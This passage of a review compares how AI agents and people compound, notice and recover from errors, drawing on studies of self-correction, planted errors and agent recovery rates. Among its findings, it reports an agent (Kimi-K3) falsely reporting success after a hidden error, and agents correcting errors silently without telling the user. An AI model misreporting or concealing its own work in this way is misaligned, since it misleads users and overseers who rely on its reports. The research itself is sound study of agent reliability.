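Practice does have large effects. In 1959 the psychologist Edward Crossman reported that workers making cigars by machine kept getting faster for about two years. But he measured speed, and the improvement came over many working days. Within a single long session, people can get worse. In Norman Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s, people watched a pointer move round a dial and had to report occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. A person adding numbers for hundreds of turns might improve at first and then tire, and it would take an experiment to compare their error rate with a model's.

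### After people make an error

People usually respond more slowly just after an error. *Post-error Slowing Reflects the Joint Impact of Adaptive and Maladaptive Processes* gives the example of someone who has sent an email to the wrong person and checks the address more carefully the next time. Psychologists disagree about whether the slowing is always useful caution. *Examining post-error performance in a complex multitasking environment* explains that when a task is so hard that errors are frequent, people slow down after their rare correct answers instead. The slowing may therefore be partly a reaction to surprise.

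Slowing also makes it hard to tell whether an error has impaired the next response, because the extra time may compensate. Adkins, Zhang and Lee (2024) avoided this problem in *People are more error-prone after committing an error* by fixing the time at which people responded. People had to press one of four keys, depending on a symbol, exactly two seconds after each trial began. The symbol appeared at a random point during those two seconds.

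Across four experiments, people were less accurate after an error, even with more than a second to prepare. The researchers estimated that, with no pause between trials and enough preparation, people had a 96 per cent chance of pressing the right key after a correct response and a 91 per cent chance after an error. A two-second pause between trials reduced the difference. When people erred again, they were also more likely to press the same key as last time.

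People therefore compound errors too, at least in simple tasks. One correct response largely removed the effect, but in two of the four experiments a second consecutive error made the next response even worse. Adkins and colleagues could not rule out lapses of attention lasting several trials as the cause. The evidence that errors cause further errors is stronger for models, because researchers can insert errors into a model's history without changing anything else.

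### Perseveration and fixation

Psychologists use the term perseveration for repeating a response that no longer fits. It can be severe after damage to the frontal lobes of the brain. In a well-known test, people sort cards by colour, shape or number and work out the rule from being told "right" or "wrong". When the tester changes the rule without warning, many people with frontal lobe damage keep using the old one despite repeatedly hearing "wrong". Gemini 3 Flash's repeated calls after failure messages look similar, but the resemblance is not evidence about the cause.

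Healthy people more often become fixed on a method. In experiments that Abraham Luchins published in 1942, people had to measure out water with three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100, the solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 once and 3 twice. After several problems like this, most people used the same method for jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, although 23 minus 3 is enough. Many then failed on jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, where the practised method doesn't work but 28 minus 3 does. People who had not practised the long method rarely failed on that problem.

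Fixation can persist when someone is looking for an alternative. In 2008 Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet showed strong chess players a position with a familiar way to win and a quicker, less familiar one. Players who had found the familiar solution said they were looking for a better one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the familiar one. When a small change to the position made that solution impossible, strong players found the quicker one. The models Cheng and colleagues tested likewise stayed close to a wrong draft after being warned not to copy it, and most did better without seeing the draft at all.

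## How well do agents notice their own errors?

An early error does less damage if the agent notices it before building on it. Suppose the agent booking the trip to Lisbon searches for flights on 15 May when the user asked for the 14th. It may notice that something is wrong with the booking without realising that the date is the error. If it does realise this, it may write "I used the wrong date" or just search again with the right one.

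The agent may also reread the user's request, start again and get the right date without noticing that its earlier search was wrong. So neither a correct result nor a failure to mention the error is strong evidence of whether the agent noticed it.

### Asking a model to review its answer

The simplest way to make a model look for errors is to ask it to. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had four models answer questions, review their answers for problems, and answer again. The table shows the accuracy of two of these models on school arithmetic and on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

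| Model and questions | First answer | After two reviews | With an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, arithmetic | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, arithmetic | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

In the last column, software compared each answer with the key and stopped the process once the answer was right, so the model didn't have to notice its own errors and couldn't replace a right answer with a wrong one. Some earlier papers that reported large gains from self-correction had used an answer key this way. Huang and colleagues found that the gains disappeared without it.

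When asked to find problems with its answers, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the arithmetic questions. When it did change an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. The wording of the request may be part of the reason, since it implies that there are problems to find. The researchers tried three wordings on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, and none raised accuracy after two reviews. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell by at most three percentage points, which could be chance with 200 questions, but Llama-2's fell by at least 20.

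### Finding the wrong step

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding an error separately from repairing it. They collected step-by-step solutions that PaLM 2, a Google model, had written to five kinds of puzzle, and marked the first wrong step in each. In one solution, PaLM 2 was sorting four words alphabetically and left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. These errors are easy for people to spot. On the four kinds of puzzle marked by hand, annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly about where the first error was.

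Five models from 2023 were tested on finding the first wrong step in a solution. GPT-4 did best and was right 53 per cent of the time. The models' judgements also predicted poorly whether the final answer was right. GPT-4 averaged about 82 when it judged the steps one at a time, on a score that gives 78 for calling every answer wrong. When the models checked in more detail, they also more often reported errors in solutions that had none.

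To test repair, the researchers deleted the first wrong step and had PaLM 2 rewrite it until it produced something different, up to eight times. PaLM 2 then finished the solution. This corrected 18 to 44 per cent of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, compared with 5 to 22 per cent when the software deleted a step at random. Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding errors is the main obstacle, but most of the wrong answers stayed wrong on every kind of puzzle even when the first error had been located. PaLM 2 was also not told what was wrong with the step, so the procedure resembles a second attempt from the right place more than a repair.

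Later models still had difficulty locating errors. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggle to find the first error in a student's solution even when they are shown a correct solution.

### When the same error comes from the user

A model's context is one long text, with markers that label each message as coming from the user, the model, a tool or the system (the developer's standing instructions). *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) used these labels to test whether models leave errors uncorrected because they can't recognise them.

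In the simplest case, the user asks what 1 + 1 is. In one version, Tsui writes the answer 3 into the model's own reply and lets the model continue from there. In the other, the same wrong answer appears in the user's message. Tsui gives an example in which the model ends its reply without comment in the first version and explains in the second that the answer is 2. The size of the difference is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the error in its own reply) / (accuracy after the error in the user's message)

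A model's blind spot is the relative fall in its accuracy when an error is in its own reply rather than in the user's message. For example, a model whose accuracy falls from 80 to 40 per cent has a blind spot of 50 per cent. In tests ranging from trivial sums to harder mathematics, the blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering, and was 41.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.

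These models could often correct the error when prompted. When Tsui added "Wait" after the error, the average blind spot shrank by 89 per cent. Tsui blames the training text, because people who write example answers usually leave out their false starts. In several popular training sets for ordinary models, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "however". In two sets generated by reasoning models, the typical example has 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. Further training of Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples generated by reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent.

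The blind spot seems to matter less for errors that models make themselves. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if the user had made them. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the rest, though this test can't establish that.

Other evidence suggests that models are better at correcting their own text than Tsui's average implies. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) altered steps in the reasoning of several open models. The models were quite capable of recovering within the same answer, sometimes acknowledging the error and sometimes correcting it without comment. The position of the error may explain part of the difference, since a model has further steps in which to recalculate after an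 error halfway through a solution, but none after a final statement such as "The answer is 3".

### The same claim under different labels

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to agents, whose contexts also contain tool results and stored memories. While an agent was solving a problem step by step, they inserted a false claim among its thoughts, such as "5 × 16 = 96" (the correct product is 80). They let the agent continue for two turns and kept only the problems on which it did not correct the claim. Then they told it to audit its reasoning and to find and correct any wrong intermediate result.

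In the baseline condition, the claim appeared only in the agent's thoughts. In the other conditions, the agent also saw an exact copy of it as a message from the user, as the output of a calculator, or as an entry in a memory supplied by the system. Starting the user's message with "Wait" did not improve results overall.

Qwen2.5-72B, one of the agents tested, also judged whether each reply explicitly rejected the claim. A second model agreed with its verdicts on 92.5 per cent of a sample of 200 replies, but on only 82.5 per cent of those that Qwen2.5-72B had written. The table shows how often agents rejected the claim, with 30 problems in each row.

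| Model and task | Own thought only | User message | Tool result | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Gemma-3-12B, arithmetic | 30% | 97% | not possible | 97% |
| Phi-4-14B, arithmetic | 20% | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
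| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, arithmetic | 67% | 73% | 67% | 90% |
| Qwen3-30B (reasoning), arithmetic | 53% | 50% | 53% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (reasoning), arithmetic | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, ordering puzzles | 0% | 80% | 57% | 63% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ordering puzzles | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple-choice logic | 67% | 73% | 83% | 80% |

In 10 of the 12 settings, at least one outside label produced a statistically significant increase. The best label in each of those settings produced an increase of between 23 and 93 percentage points. The two exceptions were GPT-OSS-20B and the multiple-choice puzzles, where agents already rejected most of the claims and had less room to improve. Nine settings still showed an effect after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. Picking the best of several labels somewhat inflates the range, but many of the differences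 are far too large for this to explain.

No label worked best on every task. The memory label did best on most of the arithmetic, and the user-message label did best on the ordering puzzles, in which the agent works out who ranks above whom. Chen and colleagues suggest that a label works best when the claim is the kind that would normally come from that source. The calculator label does not fit this explanation well, because it made almost no difference to Llama-3.3-70B even though a calculator is the most natural source of a wrong answer to a multiplication.

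### Repetition, brackets and distrust

Every outside label also repeated the false claim, so the repetition alone could have drawn the agent's attention to it. To test this, Chen and colleagues repeated the claim among the agent's own thoughts. Qwen2.5-72B then rejected it in 23 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent without the repetition and 70 per cent with the memory label.

Setting the claim apart from the surrounding text had a larger effect. With plain brackets or a similar marker around the copy, but no source given, the rate was 33 to 40 per cent. When a nonsense tag replaced "memory" in a system message, the rate was 30 per cent, so the word "memory" accounted for much of the original tag's effect.

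General warnings did not help much. Qwen2.5-72B rejected the claim in 3 per cent of cases when warned that its previous thoughts might contain errors, and in none when warned about its arithmetic. When told to restate and verify its intermediate results, it rejected the claim in 23 per cent of cases. All these controls used one model and 30 arithmetic problems, so other models might respond differently.

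Chen and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly lacked a way to treat their own thought as something separate they could name and reject. A similar effect may have helped Gemini 2.5 Flash in Sethi and colleagues' study of failed lookups, where the model almost stopped giving false answers once it had to begin with a line stating whether the lookup had worked. In both studies, the agent could say more about a problem when it had an obvious way to refer to it.

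### Silent corrections

The table measures only what agents said, and many reached the right answer without mentioning the error. Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly rejected the false claim when it appeared only among its own thoughts, but its final answer to the arithmetic problem was still right in 70 per cent of cases. Qwen2.5-72B explicitly rejected the claim in 17 per cent of cases and gave the right answer in 77 per cent.

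The outside labels did not reliably improve the final answers. With the memory label, Llama-3.3-70B rejected the claim in 87 per cent of cases and got the final answer right in 57 per cent. With the tool label, it rejected the claim in only 3 per cent and was right in 87 per cent. Final accuracy never differed significantly from the baseline, although 30 problems are too few to rule out a difference of about ten points.

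Much of the apparent failure to self-correct in this experiment is therefore a failure to report. This can still matter to an agent's user, because if the agent switches from 15 May to 14 May without saying so, the wrong date remains in the trace, where a later step or a summary may use it.

In a further test, Chen and colleagues took problems that the agent had originally solved, planted a wrong claim under each label, and counted how often it became the final answer. Qwen2.5-72B adopted the claim in 83 per cent of cases when it appeared among the model's own thoughts, but in at most 3.3 per cent when it appeared under an outside label. When the model was instructed to treat the memory as true and not to verify it, adoption rose to 70 per cent. The 83 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the same model's 77 per cent accuracy in the main experiment, when the error was also among its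 thoughts. The problems were selected differently for the two tests, so how much harm an unreported error does probably depends on details of the set-up.

The experiment can't show how often agents overlook errors in ordinary use, or how long they take to recognise them, because the researchers planted every error and discarded the problems on which the agent corrected the error unprompted. The researchers also gave the agent the exact claim to look at, so a developer who wanted to use the method would first need a way to find suspicious claims.

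### Reasoning models

Models that reason at length before answering do much better on planted errors. Tsui found that their blind spot was small, and that some had a negative one, meaning they corrected their own errors more often than the user's. After an error in its own reply, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 4.5 per cent of the time with reasoning turned off and 89.4 per cent with it on. Adding "Wait" to the reply with reasoning off raised the figure to 79.3 per cent, so much of the advantage seems to come from a tendency to reconsider.

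Results from the label experiment were less uniform. DeepSeek-R1 explicitly rejected the planted claim in all 57 trials, including those where the claim appeared only among its own thoughts. But Qwen3-30B, also with reasoning on, rejected only 53 per cent of such claims and improved by 30 points with the memory label. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, rejected 82 per cent in a smaller test of about 17 problems. Training for reasoning is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to flag its errors.

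The models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may notice errors better. In the previous section's test with wrong drafts, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 lost only a few points of accuracy after seeing a wrong solution, while smaller open models lost far more. But those solutions were in the instructions, so the test doesn't show whether the same models would catch their own errors in the middle of a long task.

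### Confidence and signals inside the model

An agent's confidence can help locate its errors only if it is lower on the steps the agent gets wrong. Suppose an agent reports 90 per cent confidence at every step and is right nine times out of ten. Its confidence is calibrated on average, but it gives no clue about which steps to check.

Studies of how well models judge their own single answers have had mixed results. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had large models estimate the probability that their answers were true, and the estimates matched the models' accuracy fairly well when the questions were suitably formatted. In 2023 Miao Xiong and colleagues asked models, including GPT-4, to state their confidence and found that they tended to overstate it. Neither study followed an agent through a long task, where every later step can look consistent because it builds on an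 early error.

A model might also carry information about an error internally without expressing it. Tsui looked for such information in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, meaning the numbers a model computes as it reads. He compared this activity when the same error was labelled as the model's own and when it was labelled as the user's. He then shifted the activity towards the pattern for the user's label while the model processed its own error. Both models corrected more errors as the shift grew, up to a point, while random shifts of the same size generally had little effect. This is good evidence that a model's internal record of who wrote something affects whether the model corrects it. The pattern can't be used to detect errors, though, because it only indicates whose text it is.

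Chen and colleagues tried to use Qwen2.5-72B's internal activity to predict whether it would reject a claim. Their classifier was right 57.3 per cent of the time, the same as always guessing the more common outcome. They examined only the model's final layer and 150 cases, so they could have missed a useful signal.

### How people notice their errors

People catch some errors almost at once. In experiments the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt published in 1966, people pressed keys in response to signals and corrected many of their wrong presses without being told they had made an error. The corrections were faster than correct responses, which suggests that people did not have to work out the answer again. They seem to have compared what they had pressed with what they had meant to press.

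People discover other errors through their effects. Reason lists three ways people detect errors: they monitor their own actions, something in their surroundings reveals the error, or another person points it out. Abigail Sellen's diary study, *Detection of Everyday Errors*, covers errors ranging from clumsy movements to errors of judgement. Her categories of detection include noticing the action itself, noticing its result, and running into an obstacle that prevents the next step. A traveller who enters the wrong date might notice it while typing, see it later on the ticket, or find out when the airport gate doesn't open.

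In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason argues that we can't easily change how people think, but we can create situations in which they are more likely to detect and correct their errors. The outside labels worked in a similar way for agents, changing how the error appeared but not the model itself.

Mistakes are harder to notice than slips, according to a passage by Reason that the Flight Safety Foundation reproduces. A better plan may not be obvious, so mistakes can go unnoticed for long periods, and people may disagree about whether something was a mistake even after someone points it out.

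Two studies from 1984 found that people notice errors in carrying out an action more readily than errors of judgement. David Woods analysed how experienced crews handled simulated emergencies at nuclear plants. The crews often caught their own errors of execution, but they did not notice when they had misjudged the state of the plant. Those misjudgements were discovered only when somebody looked at the situation with fresh eyes. Carl Martin Allwood had people think aloud while solving statistics problems, and they noticed errors of execution, such as a wrong calculation, more readily than errors in their choice of method.

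The evidence that people catch slips more readily than mistakes is consistent, but it comes from a few kinds of task. Rabbitt's experiments can't test the difference because the key presses involved almost no planning, and Sellen's diaries can't measure it because people can record only the errors they eventually discover. The size of the difference probably depends on how much feedback the task provides.

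### Do agents catch slips more readily than mistakes?

None of these studies compared how often the same agent noticed its own slips and its own mistakes. The closest evidence goes against the human pattern. People immediately catch errors like a wrong answer to 1 + 1, yet Llama-3.1-8B had a blind spot of 83 per cent on such trivial questions, not much smaller than its 89 and 97 per cent on the harder sets.

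When Rabbitt's participants slipped, they had intended to press the right key, so they could compare the wrong press with that intention. When Tsui plants an error by writing "3" into a model's reply, the model has no such comparison to make, because it never intended to write "2". Experiments with planted errors can therefore test whether models recheck their text, but not whether they notice a departure from their own plan.

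Wang's poker-playing agents are more useful here because they made their own errors. Their actions almost always matched their explicitly stated decisions, and bad decisions were much more common than slips of this kind. In a separate run, Claude Haiku 4.5's decisions differed from those of a simple reference strategy about 38 per cent of the time, although that strategy isn't perfect.

In that run, Haiku first wrote down its estimated chance of winning, the chance it needed to break even, and a rule for choosing between folding, calling and raising. Wang could classify 653 of the errors. In 38 per cent of them, Haiku had badly misjudged its chance of winning. Another 29 per cent were close decisions. In the remaining third, Haiku's estimates were reasonable, but its decision contradicted the rule it had just written. In one hand, it put its chance of winning at 42 per cent when it needed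 only 16.7 per cent to break even. Under its rule, it should have raised, but it called because the hand seemed only marginally strong.

These contradictions are mistakes in Reason's sense, because the agent misapplied a good rule and then carried out its decision. Yet they should be easy to notice, since the agent's last few lines contained everything needed to spot them. In nearly all of them, the agent erred on the side of caution. When Wang told the agent to apply the rule mechanically and leave out qualifications, the contradictions fell from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of decisions. DeepSeek-Reasoner made far fewer contradictions, which accounted for 8 per cent of its classifiable errors.

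Wang did not measure whether the agents noticed any of these errors. A program could find the contradictions by comparing each decision with the agent's stated rule, without knowing anything else about poker. This comparison would miss a misjudged chance of winning, because the decision would follow correctly from the wrong estimate. Someone would have to recalculate the chance, just as Woods's crews needed someone to look again at the plant.

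## How often do agents recover without help?

To measure how many errors an agent resolves in ordinary work, researchers have to find the errors in traces of ordinary runs and check whether the agent resolved each one. Experiments with planted errors can't provide this number. Researchers call it self-recovery when an agent resolves an error by its own further steps.

### Finding the errors in 1,259 runs

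*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 existing traces. Most came from agents that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5 to operate browsers, spreadsheets and other desktop programs. The rest came from an agent that used GPT-5 to carry out tasks on websites. None of these models is among the leading models of autumn 2026.

In one run, the agent was looking up a flight on the Delta Air Lines website. At step 3 it selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it typed "SEA" there. It recognised the problem at step 5 and reopened the site at step 8.

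Two language models, GPT-6.1-sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, independently marked where each error began, where the agent recognised it and where it resolved it. Three researchers then checked every label. When the two models disagreed, the researchers reread the whole trace and decided together. The researchers could see the models' labels as they checked, which may have influenced them. They did not report how often they agreed with one another.

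Agents resolved 725 of the 1,403 errors. In 172 of these cases, the trace doesn't show the agent recognizing the error before fixing it. For example, an agent might keep switching between two product pages after it has learned which product fits the budget, then choose the right one.

### Recovery rates by model

On desktop tasks, agents resolved 54.8 per cent of their errors. On web tasks, the figure was 32.8 per cent.

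| Model and tasks | Runs | Errors | Share resolved | Unresolved errors per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 35 |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 31 |
| GPT-5, web | 273 | 201 | 32.8% | 49 |

An agent's reliability depends on how many errors it makes as well as the share it recovers from. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved a larger share of its errors than Kimi K2.5, but Kimi made fewer errors and so left slightly fewer unresolved.

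The difference between desktop and web tasks is hard to interpret because the models, software and tasks all differed. The web traces also lacked the original screenshots, so the researchers may have been unable to confirm some recoveries.

The three desktop models can be compared more fairly on the tasks where all of them made errors. On those tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 64.4 per cent of its errors, Kimi K2.5 52.7 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 43.8 per cent. The models often succeeded on different tasks. Of the tasks where at least one model resolved all its errors, only one model did so on 52.9 per cent and all three on 7.8 per cent. Some of this variation could be luck, since the comparison uses about one run per model on each task.

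When agents did recover, they usually did so quickly, with a median of two steps after the error on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. They typically recognized the error in about one step, but the time they then took to correct it varied more. The slowest recoveries took 78 steps on the desktop and 48 on the web. These figures leave out errors that agents never resolved, so they don't show how long an error typically lasts.

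### How repair lengthens a run

The earlier formula for the length of a run assumed that agents never correct an error. Suppose instead that they repair a share r of their errors. If p is still the chance of getting a step right, the chance that a step introduces a lasting error becomes (1 − p)(1 − r). The run length that an agent completes with probability s is then

H = ln(s) / ln(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))

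If an agent gets 99 per cent of steps right (p = 0.99) and repairs 55 per cent of its errors (r = 0.55, about the desktop rate), each step has a 0.45 per cent chance of introducing a lasting error. The task length that the agent has an even chance of completing rises from 69 steps without repairs to about 154. With the web rate of about 0.33, it rises to about 103. An agent that repaired nine errors in ten would reach 693 steps, the same as one that made a tenth as many errors and repaired none.

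This calculation is only illustrative. It assumes that every step is equally likely to go wrong, and that the chance of repair doesn't depend on the task or on earlier errors. It also assumes that a repair undoes all the harm, and that any unrepaired error ruins the task. It ignores the steps that repairs take, but this makes little difference because a run of 154 steps contains only about 1.5 errors on average.

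The last two assumptions don't fit the evidence. Of the 1,259 runs, 727 contained at least one error. Agents completed the task in only 60.0 per cent of the runs where they resolved every error. The rest may have failed because the agents ran out of steps or made errors that the researchers missed. Agents also completed the task in 20.6 per cent of the runs where they resolved none of their errors, so some errors evidently didn't affect the result.

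Runs in which agents resolved only some of their errors did no better, with a completion rate of 18.0 per cent. Partial recovery may still help, because these runs may have had more problems to begin with. Each must contain at least two errors, whereas a run with no recovery may contain only one. The high completion rate after full recovery could likewise come partly from easier tasks.

### Recovering from the same type of error again

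Duan and colleagues also asked whether recovering from one error helps agents recover from later ones. They paired each resolved error with every later error in the same run, which gave 613 pairs. Agents resolved the later error in 76.0 per cent of pairs where it was of the same type, such as typing into the wrong field again, and in 47.5 per cent of pairs where it was of a different type.

The paper suggests that agents reuse what worked the first time, but the same pattern would appear if some types of error were easier to resolve than others. For example, agents that never learn might face two equally common types of error and resolve 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other. Four-fifths of the errors they resolve would then be of the easier type. After resolving one error, they would resolve the next 68 per cent of the time if both were of the same type (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2),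 and 32 per cent of the time if the types differed. This gap is larger than the one in the study.

The way pairs are counted could add to the effect. A run in which an agent makes and resolves the same error ten times contributes 45 pairs, so a few repetitive runs can make up a large share of the total. An agent that keeps repeating an error has also failed to learn to avoid it.

The evidence on speed has a similar weakness. When an agent resolved two errors of the same type, the later recovery took no more steps than the earlier one in 79.4 per cent of pairs, compared with 52.5 per cent when the errors were of different types. But this measure counts ties as evidence of learning, and ties are probably common because the typical recovery takes two steps. A better test would compare errors of one type that follow an earlier recovery with errors of the same type that don't.

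### Some errors are easier to recover from

Some types of error are much harder to recover from than others. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, built 1,216 tests from the failed runs of 12 agents that operate a computer through its screen. Experts found the action that caused each failure and corrected any earlier, unrelated errors. Software then replayed the run to a point up to five steps after the error. The agent under test took over from there and was shown the earlier steps as its own history.

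The table shows how often five agents, on average, went on to complete the task after some of these errors.

| Error | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Typing the wrong text | 45.4% |
| Clicking the wrong button or menu item | 43.1% |
| Leaving out a necessary step | 28.6% |
| Choosing a wrong value or option | 22.8% |
| Misunderstanding the user's goal | 16.7% |
| Working on the wrong file, cells or slide | 12.7% |
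| Not stopping when the task is finished or impossible | 11.1% |

Agents recovered more often from errors that look like slips, such as mistyping, than from misunderstandings of the task, which are mistakes in Reason's sense. People similarly notice slips more readily than mistakes. The match is only approximate, because an agent might open the wrong file through either a slip or a mistake. Some error types were also rare, with typing errors in only 21 of the original runs and failures to stop in 13.

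The later a model took control after an error, the less likely it was to recover. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 46.1 per cent of tasks when it took control one step after the error and 33.5 per cent when it took control five steps after. For GPT 5.1, the figures were 16.5 and 11.2 per cent.

GPT 5.1 did much better when a small model, Jedi-7B, chose where on the screen to click. The pair completed 44.2 per cent of tasks one step after the error, but detected errors in roughly a third of cases, about as often as GPT 5.1 alone. GPT 5.1 alone therefore seems to have often failed because it couldn't carry out the repair.

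### Taking over a run after a hidden error

Newer models have similar trouble with errors that stay hidden for longer. For *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 619 failed runs on long tasks involving several desktop programs. Each agent then took over copies of its own failed runs 0 to 25 steps after the error, with no warning that anything was wrong. It had up to 100 more steps and three attempts.

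| Model | Errors recognised | Tasks completed in at least one of three attempts | Shorter source tasks from a clean start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 16 to 32% | 19 to 26% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 to 44% | 0 to 8% | 68.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 8 to 19% | 7 to 23% | 66.9% |

The ranges cover the different takeover points. GPT 5.5 did not get steadily worse as the takeover point moved further from the error, but the later points used fewer and different cases, so the points can only be compared roughly.

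Recognising the error made little difference. On average, the six agents succeeded in 15.6 per cent of attempts when they recognised the error and 12.2 per cent when they did not. Agents often identified an error but then left the affected data unchanged or corrected only some of the consequences.

These rates are much lower than the 54.8 per cent in Duan and colleagues' desktop tasks, but the two studies measured different things. Hu and colleagues required the agent to finish the whole task. They also included only errors that the agent had failed to undo the first time, which left out those that agents fix within a step or two.

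The errors in their study also took a median of 17 steps to become evident. In one run, a user asked for his usual order from the restaurant chain Sweetgreen. Kimi-K3 failed to open his order history at step 3, continued anyway, and falsely reported success at step 43. Together, the studies suggest that agents quickly correct many errors when the next screen reveals them, but seldom recover from errors that remain hidden.

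Training on successful recoveries can help. Hu and colleagues further trained the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 of them, and the share of its errors that it recognised rose from 19.9 to 35.2 per cent. A similar amount of training on ordinary successful runs raised the share only to 23.6 per cent. Yet when the trained model took over the original model's failed runs 20 or more steps after the error, it still completed none of the tasks. On Kimi-K3's failed runs, it completed 15 per cent of the tasks when it took over 20 steps after the error, and 9 per cent when it took over after 25.

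### Conversations that start with a wrong guess

Agents can also start badly because the user hasn't yet told them everything. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied this by splitting complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user gave to the model one message at a time. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will answer three hours, and then has to revise that to five.

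Across six kinds of task, 15 models performed on average 39 per cent worse when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. The models included o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were strong at the time. Given all the pieces in a single message, the models did about 95 per cent as well as with the original wording, so splitting the instruction had lost little information.

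Laban and colleagues conclude that models answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely too much on their first answers. A further test on four of the tasks supports this. GPT-4o scored 59.1 per cent when the information came in pieces, 76.6 per cent when the user also repeated everything in a last message, and 90.9 per cent when the same list opened a fresh conversation. The model therefore scored about 14 points lower when the conversation still contained the earlier exchange, including its own premature answers.

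Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that newer models such as GPT-5.2 also do worse in these conversations. They attribute this to how the user and model communicate. They argue that an early guess is reasonable because developers train models to be helpful. The simulated user never objects to a wrong assumption, so the model may take the next message as agreement. They also argue that a more capable model can't recover information the user has left out. That may be true of many real conversations, but in this test the user had supplied all the necessary information by the end.

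Starting again is often better than continuing. The models' best attempts at each task were only about 16 per cent worse than with full instructions, but their best and worst attempts differed by about 50 points. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to start a new conversation with all their requirements in one message. An agent that has already changed files or made bookings can't start over so easily.

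### Recovery rates in people

None of these studies gave people the same tasks as the agents, so none provides a human rate that is directly comparable. The closest figures come from the two 1984 studies of how people notice errors. Allwood's participants noticed roughly two-thirds of their errors in statistics problems. Woods's nuclear crews caught about half of their errors of execution but none of their misjudgements of the plant's state.

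These figures look similar to the agents' rates on desktop tasks, but they count errors that people noticed, and people don't always repair the errors they notice. The studies also used different tasks and defined errors differently. They therefore can't show whether people or agents recover more often.

### Predicting which errors will last

If agents resolve about half their errors without help, a developer may want to reserve outside help for the other half. Duan and colleagues built a program called ReCoF to predict, when an error occurs, whether the agent will resolve it. The program receives the goal and up to five steps of the trace, the last of which is the error, along with any screenshots from those steps.

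In ReCoF, several small classifiers trained on past errors and their outcomes estimate the chance that an error will last. A language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, reads the same stretch of the run and gives a yes-or-no answer. ReCoF then weights the classifiers' estimates according to that answer and the model the agent is using.

The table shows results on 238 desktop errors from tasks the developers had not used for training. The first row gives the accuracy of always predicting recovery.

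| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always predicting recovery | 55.8% | 63.5% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy of GLM-5.3-Flash alone | 70.0% | 76.2% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy of ReCoF | 73.8% | 76.5% | 77.1% |
| Share of lasting errors that ReCoF identified | 74.7% | 64.4% | 58.9% |

ReCoF was clearly better than guessing at predicting which errors would last, but for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it hardly improved on asking a language model. The larger gain for Kimi K2.5 is based on only 55 errors. The agent went on to resolve about three in ten of the errors that ReCoF predicted would last.

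ReCoF's task was also easier in the test than it would be in practice, because the researchers specified which step contained the error. They did not intervene in any run, so they can't say whether help would have rescued the agents that needed it. The prediction also doesn't account for the harm an error does before the agent resolves it. For example, an agent may be likely to notice that it has chosen the wrong flight, but it could pay for the ticket first.

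## Do agents learn from their errors?

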